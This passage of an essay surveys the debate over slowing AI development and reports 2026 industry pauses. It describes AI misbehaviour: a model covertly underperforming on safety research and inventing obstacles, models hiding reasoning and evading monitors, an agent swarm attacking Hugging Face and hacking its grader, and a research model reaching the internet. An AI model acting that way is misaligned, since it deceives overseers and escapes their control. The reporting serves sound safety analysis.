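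Some policies may avoid the conflict between speed and safety. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments can reduce the risk from AI without meaningfully slowing innovation. They recommend that governments avoid overregulating for now while building their ability to respond later.

IFP thinks the original idea was too narrow because it considered only the risks of new technology, not the benefits. Markets can also deliver good technologies in the wrong order. IFP cites the grantmaker Jacob Trefethen's list of achievable medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year. Few of the people who need them can pay much, so companies have little reason to hurry. Including benefits makes the idea more appealing to progress advocates, but it also makes it easier to call almost any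 useful research "differential".

### Choosing the wrong technologies

Many technologies help attackers as well as defenders. AI that designs vaccines may also help design viruses. Safety researchers helped develop a way of training language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, which set off the AI boom. Supporters of differential development also disagree about what counts as protective. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, whereas Buterin fears that it would concentrate power.

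The best reply is to choose technologies that act directly on the harm, such as masks and air filters, which are hard to turn into weapons. This rule favours simple physical defences over general research, including much of the research that AI companies call safety work.

Forecasts can also be badly wrong. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers later used it to develop stealth aircraft. Sandberg answers that some dangers are predictable because they follow from a technology's basic properties. Long before physicists built a nuclear bomb, they knew it would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy.

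Unnecessary defences also usually do little harm. An unneeded lamp, for example, wastes only some money and electricity. Wrongly delaying a useful technology can lead to deaths, so slowing a technology down should require stronger evidence than building a defence.

### Leaving the dangerous work alone

Building defensive technologies doesn't stop anyone from building dangerous ones. Solar panels became cheap, yet carbon emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024. Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his first essay was that superintelligent AI might be only about six years away, too soon to rely on defences alone. He now supports making people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that isn't enough, a way to slow AI by temporarily shutting down most of the world's computing power.

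One of his liability proposals would also speed up defence. If an AI system hijacked a company's computers or laboratory equipment to cause a catastrophe, the company would have to pay some of the damages. This would give every owner of such equipment a reason to secure it. But as with other kinds of liability, the incentive would be weak for catastrophes that would leave nobody to sue.

Even slowing AI would only give defenders more time. Buterin estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. Defences would have to be ready by then. IFP is more hopeful about cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same AI as attackers and install fixes quickly. But it warns that government agencies are slow to buy new software, so the systems that most need protection may be among the last to get it.

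### What happens to everything else

Ord points out that if speeding up all progress would do harm, but speeding up some parts would do good, then speeding up only the remaining parts is probably worse than speeding up everything. This is uncomfortable for progress advocates.

In Ord's example of a progress-driven end, advancing everything by a year loses one year at today's quality of life. If advancing only the protective technologies by a year would gain the equivalent of three such years, and the effects simply add up, then advancing the rest by a year must lose four. Even if the effects don't simply add up, advancing only the rest is still worse than advancing everything, as long as advancing the protective technologies does some good when everything else advances too.

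One reply is that Ord's first condition may be false. He doesn't claim that speeding up all progress is harmful, and if doing so is beneficial, speeding up the remaining parts might be too. Another reply is that "the rest" could include both a cure for arthritis and a new way to make viruses more contagious, so some parts could be beneficial even if the total is harmful. Protective technologies also depend on general progress. For example, monitoring sewage for unknown viruses became affordable because biologists had made DNA sequencing cheap for other reasons.

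These replies help only up to a point. If the total is negative, each beneficial technology that progress advocates remove from "the rest" makes what remains look worse. They can defend most of science this way, but eventually they have to say what they would slow down. Ord suggests the answer might be to promote moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay scientific, technological and economic progress in general.

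Progress advocates at IFP already accept some restraint. They support screening DNA orders and using export controls to keep advanced AI technology from the Chinese government. Both policies limit who can use a technology without requiring the researchers who develop it to slow down.

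## Arguments particular to slowing AI

Screening DNA orders is a small burden on biologists. Slowing AI would be a much larger sacrifice for progress advocates, because many of them expect AI to become the largest source of growth in history. Many risk researchers consider it the most likely cause of human extinction, and some people believe both. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, then called its risks serious. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes the passage with a reply from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", meaning slow the improvement of the most capable models.

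The general arguments about speed apply poorly to AI. Differential development works best when protective and dangerous technologies are separate products, but a single general-purpose AI model can be both protective and dangerous. Disagreements about the distant future also matter less when the danger may be close. At a pure time preference of 1% a year, a catastrophe five years away still has 95% of the weight it would have today, and it would end either Cowen's 700-year future or a billion-year one.

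The argument therefore depends more on what people expect from AI itself. Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes two schools. People in one expect a change about as big as the Industrial Revolution, and their first instinct is to ask who will share in it. People in the other think AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away, and can't understand why anyone is still building it.

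### Where people stand

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues against stopping or slowing AI development. He writes that nobody can foresee the results of AI, just as nobody at the start of printing foresaw what it would lead to. He answers predictions of extinction with "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He thinks stories of destruction persuade people too easily because they are much simpler to tell than stories about how a transformed world would hold together.

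Cowen also denied that stopping AI would preserve the world people know. With war in Ukraine and tension over Taiwan, he thought the long calm of American dominance might be ending anyway. He argued that since people face radical uncertainty either way, they may as well gain AI's benefits, including help with other existential risks and a longer American lead. He still supports research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and has funded some of it.

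His agnosticism is uneven, since he won't forecast what AI will do but confidently forecasts that international cooperation will fail. Extinction could also be fairly likely even if every route to it is unlikely. Fifty independent routes with a 0.2% chance each together give a chance of almost 10%.

The blogger Scott Alexander accused Cowen of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), Cowen called this a gross misrepresentation and complained that Alexander had ignored China and the fact that AI was "happening anyway". In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner, whose own growth model favours speed, objected that Cowen had also thought recent AI progress unpredictable, yet some people had predicted it, and they were the ones now worried about alignment. Their record deserves some weight,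 though forecasting what AI can do is easier than forecasting whether people will lose control of it.

Crawford treats AI as a serious hazard that people can manage. In *Four lenses on AI risks* (2023), he compared it to buggy software, a complex system that fails in unexpected ways, an employee whose interests differ from the employer's, and a more advanced society meeting a weaker one. Testing before release, which he supports, is a good way to deal with bugs but a poor defense against a more advanced society. He has also questioned the claim that an AI with almost any goal would try to seize power, since doing so has its own drawbacks and risks.

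Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and building society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. Resilience would help people cope with hacking, job losses and perhaps an engineered epidemic. It would do much less against an AI system that had escaped human control and could outthink the defenders.

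In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues for what he calls capability restraint. He starts from the fact that making each new level of AI safe takes time. He argues that anyone who admits humanity might need more time than it has, yet opposes all restraint, is in effect saying that in such a case "our plan is to die". He mainly wants people to "build the brakes", so that governments and companies can slow down if the evidence gets worse, and doesn't conclude that everyone should stop now. This is easier to defend than a pause, because the argument holds even if the chance of needing the brakes is modest. But he worries that international restraint could concentrate power or let authoritarian governments get ahead.

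Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the strongest position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems without choosing or understanding the goals those systems end up with, that a superintelligence would pursue such goals at humanity's expense, and that nobody would get a second try. They want a worldwide ban, with inspectors monitoring anyone who owns more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and governments willing to destroy data centres that break the rules. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) also calls for a prohibition, without waiting for "another warning shot".

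### Who leads if one developer stops

Cowen asked why Americans should wait and get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. AI companies make a similar argument about one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats Anthropic's statement that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation the world needs.

*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker 2026), a post sponsored by the automation company Mechanize, argues that slowing AI might be dangerous. Monitoring and delay are expensive, so a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused now, the others would catch up, and everyone would take more risks.

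The argument for saving a lead depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. A company with a six-month lead can spend up to six months on precautions before its competitors catch up. If the work takes three months, that is enough, and the company should save its lead for when it matters. But no company's lead is long enough if the work takes five years, so saving it would achieve little.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the second case is more accurate. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is "nowhere near that long". He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then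 as slowly as possible without losing.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that thieves can steal a company's algorithmic discoveries even if the company never uses them to build a dangerous model. A careful company that advances quickly may therefore help careless competitors behind it.

A race between countries to build superintelligence carries additional risks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the claim that the United States must build superintelligence first because whoever does so will gain a decisive military advantage. If that is true and China knows it, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the project succeeded. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own country if people lost control of it. If they kept control, whoever commanded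 it could probably overpower a democracy's checks and balances.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In the more familiar *prisoner's dilemma*, each would race regardless of what the other did. The invented payoffs below show the difference.

| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
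| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 2 |

In a trust dilemma, if q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better than racing when 4q > 3q + 2(1 − q), or q > 2/3. Inspections can raise q above that threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does, so inspections would have to come with penalties.

This is a strong reply to people who want to race for military dominance, but a weaker one to Cowen, who hopes only to extend American leadership "just a bit more". Katzke and Futerman also expect inspectors to easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That looks doubtful now that the companies with the most capable models sell them to the public.

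### Whether safety research needs the best models

Many supporters of speed think it helps safety research. Cowen told Alexander that "we can't fix for more safety until we see more of the progress". Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that alignment researchers learn from experiments on real systems, so halting the development of those systems would slow alignment research too. Bostrom's plan to develop quickly and pause just before launch relies on the same idea. Capable models can also do some of the research. Carlsmith considers this very important because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, but he adds that AI systems doing the research would also need time.

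OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) gives evidence for both sides. After staff noticed the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles, they gave it matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when staff presented the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when they presented it as safety research. It didn't disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

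An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Researchers who had only GPT-5.6 Sol could not have studied this problem, which supports Cowen and Belrose's argument. But the newer model did over a third less of the safety work than of the matching capabilities work. If AI speeds up dangerous research more than protective research, the acceleration is unbalanced in the way that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model shows to be harmful.

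The gap may be fixable. OpenAI linked it to the model's ethical doubts, and the model should arguably have openly refused some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI also found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but it couldn't identify the exact cause. Without knowing why its research assistant is holding back, OpenAI can't be sure that the next model will be better.

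Even if safety research needs capable models, it doesn't follow that developers should build the next one immediately. Researchers could spend a year on GPT-6 Astra and learn a great deal that they couldn't have learned from GPT-5.6 Sol. The argument supports reaching a new level of capability and staying there for a while. It supports continuous speed only if researchers run out of useful experiments on a model within a few months. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to think the opposite. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

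### Stored-up progress

Belrose also worried about an *overhang*. If a pause stops companies from training larger models but not from buying chips or improving algorithms, the first model trained after the pause could be far more capable than the last one trained before it. People would then have to adapt all at once to changes that would otherwise have come gradually.

Suppose that each year companies' computing power doubles and better algorithms triple what each unit of it can achieve. "Effective computing power" then grows sixfold a year. The table shows the largest possible jump after a three-year halt in training.

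| What continues during the halt | Effective computing power of the next model |
|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 216 times the last model's |
| Algorithms only | 27 times |
| Chips only | 8 times |
| Neither | The same |

Developers would have reached the same 216-fold increase over the three years without the halt, so the halt makes the increase more sudden but not larger. Governments that ended a halt by agreement could raise the limit in steps, so a sudden jump is most likely if the halt collapses and developers rush to train the biggest models they can.

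The rate of algorithmic progress also limits how long a halt can last. Carlsmith notes that officials can monitor large data centres much more easily than ideas, so any computing power that escapes the rules becomes more dangerous each year. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a hidden project with 1% of the computing power of the last legal model would match that model after about four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). If the rules also slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5 times a year, it would take more than eleven years.

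The fear of an overhang conflicts with wolajacy's fear that a pause would end the investment boom. If the boom ended, companies short of money would not buy chips for models they couldn't train, so the overhang would be small. A critic can worry about both outcomes, but should not count both as likely harms of the same pause.

Rapid development itself causes a lag. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) describes overhangs that advances in models create, and thinks AI companies would benefit strategically from time to reduce them. Venkatesh Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) argues for going more slowly on accelerationist grounds, with the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that organizations set the pace of AI's effects, a moderate slowdown might delay AI's benefits less than opponents of a slowdown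 fear.

This kind of lag is a reason to prefer pacing to a complete stop. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls halting and then resuming from a worse position a "blunder", but sees more promise in adjusting the speed as security and resilience allow. Leicht complains that nobody has worked out what pacing would mean in practice.

### Knowing when to brake

Carlsmith's brakes are useful only if someone can tell when to use them. Expert opinion gives reason for concern but doesn't show precisely when to slow down. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

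Cowen prefers to consult the markets, and in September 2026 he was still challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026) replies in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that most of the investment advice he has had from such people was optimistic, such as to buy shares in Nvidia. Someone who expects AI to end poverty and someone who fears that it will end humanity both expect it to be extremely powerful, so they may buy the same shares. Share prices are therefore better evidence of how capable investors expect AI to become than of how dangerous it is, especially since nobody could collect on a bet that everyone dies.

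Direct tests of the models should be more informative, but they are getting harder to interpret. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated computer systems, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute thinks no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

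Developers could run a safety test carefully and still learn almost nothing if a dangerous model can hide what it is doing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a safe model passes the test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model passes only half the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 12%. If a dangerous model passes 90% of the time because it can hide what it is doing, a pass lowers the chance only to about 19%.

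METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. This is mildly reassuring about the summer of 2026, but less so about later periods as models become more capable.

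One popular proposal would make companies justify each release with a *safety case*, a structured argument that the model won't cause harm or escape control. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had answered them. Westover objects mainly that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may not work as quickly as the driver expects.

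Poor measurement counts against any plan to go at full speed until the danger becomes clear. Such a plan needs better measurements than a plan to slow down early, because it leaves less time to correct a mistake. But poor measurement doesn't automatically favour slowing down. Cowen draws the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance, and an unnecessary halt would do real harm.

### Stopping alone or waiting for a joint halt

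In November 2026 these disagreements split the risk researchers. In *Against SURA*, Alexander criticized a strategy he named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", which he defined as holding that companies that take alignment seriously should stop even if rivals continue, their employees should quit, and concerned countries should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a worldwide pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen. His fallback, Plan C, is for careful companies to stay ahead, pause among themselves near the critical point, and release a safe AI just before the careless companies catch up. He fears that pressing the careful companies to stop now would ruin Plan C, and he thinks it would also hurt the chances of Plan A.

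Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that people building something that might kill everyone should have a very good reason not to stop. He and Alexander both support a worldwide pause, and Mowshowitz accepts that people should prepare for it to fail, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. They disagree about the effect of modest steps. Mowshowitz thinks extreme versions of the strategy could damage Plan C, but that reasonable ones, such as people resigning and explaining why, would probably help both plans.

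An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if there is a joint halt, and there is a 10% chance of a joint halt if the careful company keeps going. Suppose also that if the company stops, a halt becomes more likely, which Alexander doubts, but a careless rival takes the lead if no halt follows.

| Survival if the careful company leads | Survival if the careless rival leads | Chance of a joint halt needed to justify stopping |
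|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 46% |
| 45% | 40% | 19% |
| 15% | 10% | 16% |

In the first row, stopping would have to make a joint halt more than four times as likely. In the others, a much smaller effect is enough. So the case for stopping alone depends on how much safer the careful company is and on how dangerous AI is in general. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that both companies would almost certainly kill everyone has little to lose by stopping.

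Opinion among risk researchers seems to have moved towards stopping AI. In 2025 Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 132 Part 2* that few people worried about extinction from AI wanted a pause, and a poll on the EA Forum found that only 26% favoured stopping or pausing AI globally. A year later, Alexander thought he was arguing against a consensus for stopping unilaterally.

Buterin objected to Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, but every country and company can tell itself that it is the good one and must get there first. Alexander answered with analogies, arguing for example that wanting peace doesn't oblige Ukraine to surrender, and that wanting nuclear disarmament doesn't oblige a country to give up its weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026) quotes these analogies at length in *Better Analogies to Joining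 the AI Race* and offers a different one, in which drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government and a militia decides to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the militia or arrest it too.

The analogies differ in whether joining the race adds to the danger. A country that keeps nuclear weapons as a deterrent hopes never to use them, but in Plan C the careful company intends to build the dangerous system, and its good intentions won't protect anyone if it loses control. Alexander's analogies work if careful developers are much less likely to lose control than careless ones, but nobody can yet measure that difference.

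Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving prefers a conditional one, which ends if rivals don't follow. A company pausing unilaterally could stop only its largest training runs or its smaller capabilities research as well. It could also define the pause to suit how its own teams work, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with every rival. Irving also disputes Alexander's view that companies would agree to a conditional pause more easily than to a simple one. A conditional pause would require them to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, and he thinks companies tend not to act on such evidence.

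## How AI companies and governments have handled pace

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the first prominent call for an AI pause, an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. No leading company acted on the letter for more than three years after it was published.

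Andreessen published his manifesto that October. He argued that slowing AI leads to deaths, and he listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a long campaign against technology. American policy soon moved toward his position. He backed Trump in the 2024 election, and Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI immediately after taking office in January 2025. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government.

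Andreessen has also compared resistance to AI with Britain's "red flag" laws, under which a man had to walk ahead of each vehicle carrying a flag. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *The red flag (not that one)*, replies that Parliament wrote those laws for steam traction engines, which scared horses, and dropped the flag in 1878, before anyone had built a petrol car. From 1931 Britain tried having no speed limit, and in 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists. Britain introduced a 30 mph limit in built-up areas in 1935, this time with real enforcement, and deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year. This is a good answer to the idea that speed limits only do harm, but Britain corrected its mistake after people had died, which would be impossible after an extinction.

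In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. No government adopted the ban. Unlike the pause requested in the 2023 letter, which had a fixed minimum length, the ban would end only with scientific agreement and public support, so it was more likely to raise fears that it would never end.

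### How Amodei came to favour slowing down

Amodei used to think a little caution would be enough. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a 2025 podcast episode hosted by Patrick Collison's brother John, he suggested accepting 9% economic growth instead of 10% to "buy insurance against all of these risks". At 9%, an economy takes about eleven years to grow as much as it would in ten years at 10%. Early in 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue developing it.

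His company's position shifted over the summer. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic suggested in June that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. In July, Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reported on a letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools a slowdown would need, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

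Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee, resigned. Yglesias (2026) explains in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* that Coxon believed an AI that could improve itself had a real chance of causing human extinction. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down.

The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Other evidence is mixed. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that its models' errors in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself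 Yet* (2026). But by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

Amodei's second reason was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the agents to attack those targets, which were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that was grading its performance. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the whole internet. That forecast could easily be wrong, but the behaviour it is based on has already happened, and he says milder incidents have occurred at Anthropic and elsewhere.

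He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He argues that researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is using the argument that safety research needs capable models, this time in favour of slowing down. But he also says society needs more time to deliberate about AI, and that reason applied just as well in 2023.

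The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Some banks already have government supervisors embedded in this way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models.
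3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

Amodei thought that even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

### Who agreed, and who objected

Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk posted that "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave more cautious support.

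Trump rejected the proposed slowdown the next day, telling reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were warning of dangers that wouldn't happen, though he allowed that guardrails were possible. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, points out that the companies whose call he rejected build most of the models America is using to race China. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, reports that Beijing denounced the essay's proposal as fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook".

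Both governments were reacting partly to the idea that slowing down would help the other side. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. If so, a domestic slowdown would shrink America's lead less than one might expect, but would still shrink it somewhat, since Chinese companies also do their own research.

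The second step soon raised a problem under competition law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, but a company may decide on its own to slow down. Amodei had therefore asked for an antitrust waiver. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Eight days after the essay, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, and had based much of their complaint on such public statements. They allege an illegal agreement that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

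The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly can save money and protect their market shares. A government could reduce that danger by setting the limits itself rather than leaving them to the companies.

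The first step has gone better. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House, despite Trump's remarks, recommended similar arrangements for the whole industry in its *Accord on Super Intelligence*. On the third step, the United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful in an emergency but doesn't slow AI development.

### What the companies stopped doing

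OpenAI has paused some of its training twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). A broader pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also delayed the launch of its Astra model in September to strengthen its safeguards.

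On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns by predicting text. This was Anthropic's main delay, and it was not a response to an accident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run it. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

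After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it for research into making later models more capable.

OpenAI's second pause looks like the safety improvements of the industrial age, which usually followed an accident. Anthropic's delay is closer to the foresight that Crawford thinks powerful technologies will require. Both companies stopped without an agreement, and neither seems to have lost its place near the front of the field. This is some evidence against the view that competition makes unilateral pauses impossible, but only for pauses this short.

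### How many days a delay buys

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project modeled when dangerous capabilities would arrive with and without the delay, and estimated a median difference of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research. A simpler calculation than the project's shows how this works. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast. During the 42 days without it, the company does 42 days' work at the old speed, when it could have done 42 × s. Catching up at the new speed takes

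42 × (1 − 1/s) days.

| What happens during the six weeks | Delay |
|---|---|
| Research continues without a model that would speed it up by 7% | 2.7 days |
| Research continues without a model that would speed it up by 50% | 14 days |
| Research continues without a model that would double its speed | 21 days |
| All research stops | 42 days |

The calculation assumes that later models arrive on schedule. If each of them also came six weeks late, dangerous capabilities would be delayed by closer to six weeks. Stopping research along with training would have a similar effect.

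A single company can't delay AI development worldwide by more than its lead over its rivals, so a longer delay would require them to slow down too.

Waiting periods do more because they apply to every new model. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates, which are all highly uncertain. The estimates assume that the wait applies throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development.

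| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic might go through six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because the company could keep using its older models for research. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90, when the driver should stop. After reading the second essay, he thought 85 km/h would have been a fairer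 figure than 50.

By this estimate, even the longer waiting period would gain less than six months, while Amodei gave a year as the low end of the time that could greatly reduce the risk. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's own plan, *AI 2040*, which calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

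However, a pause can also be judged by the safety work done during it. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. OpenAI gained very little time from its 11-day pause, but it came out with a faster way to stop a runaway job. Outsiders can judge the security work only if the embedded evaluators can report on it.

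### Speed limits in Congress

Amodei's second essay outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is the 60-to-90-day waiting period, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. The government could also block a model's release, or its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

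*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Effect on speed |
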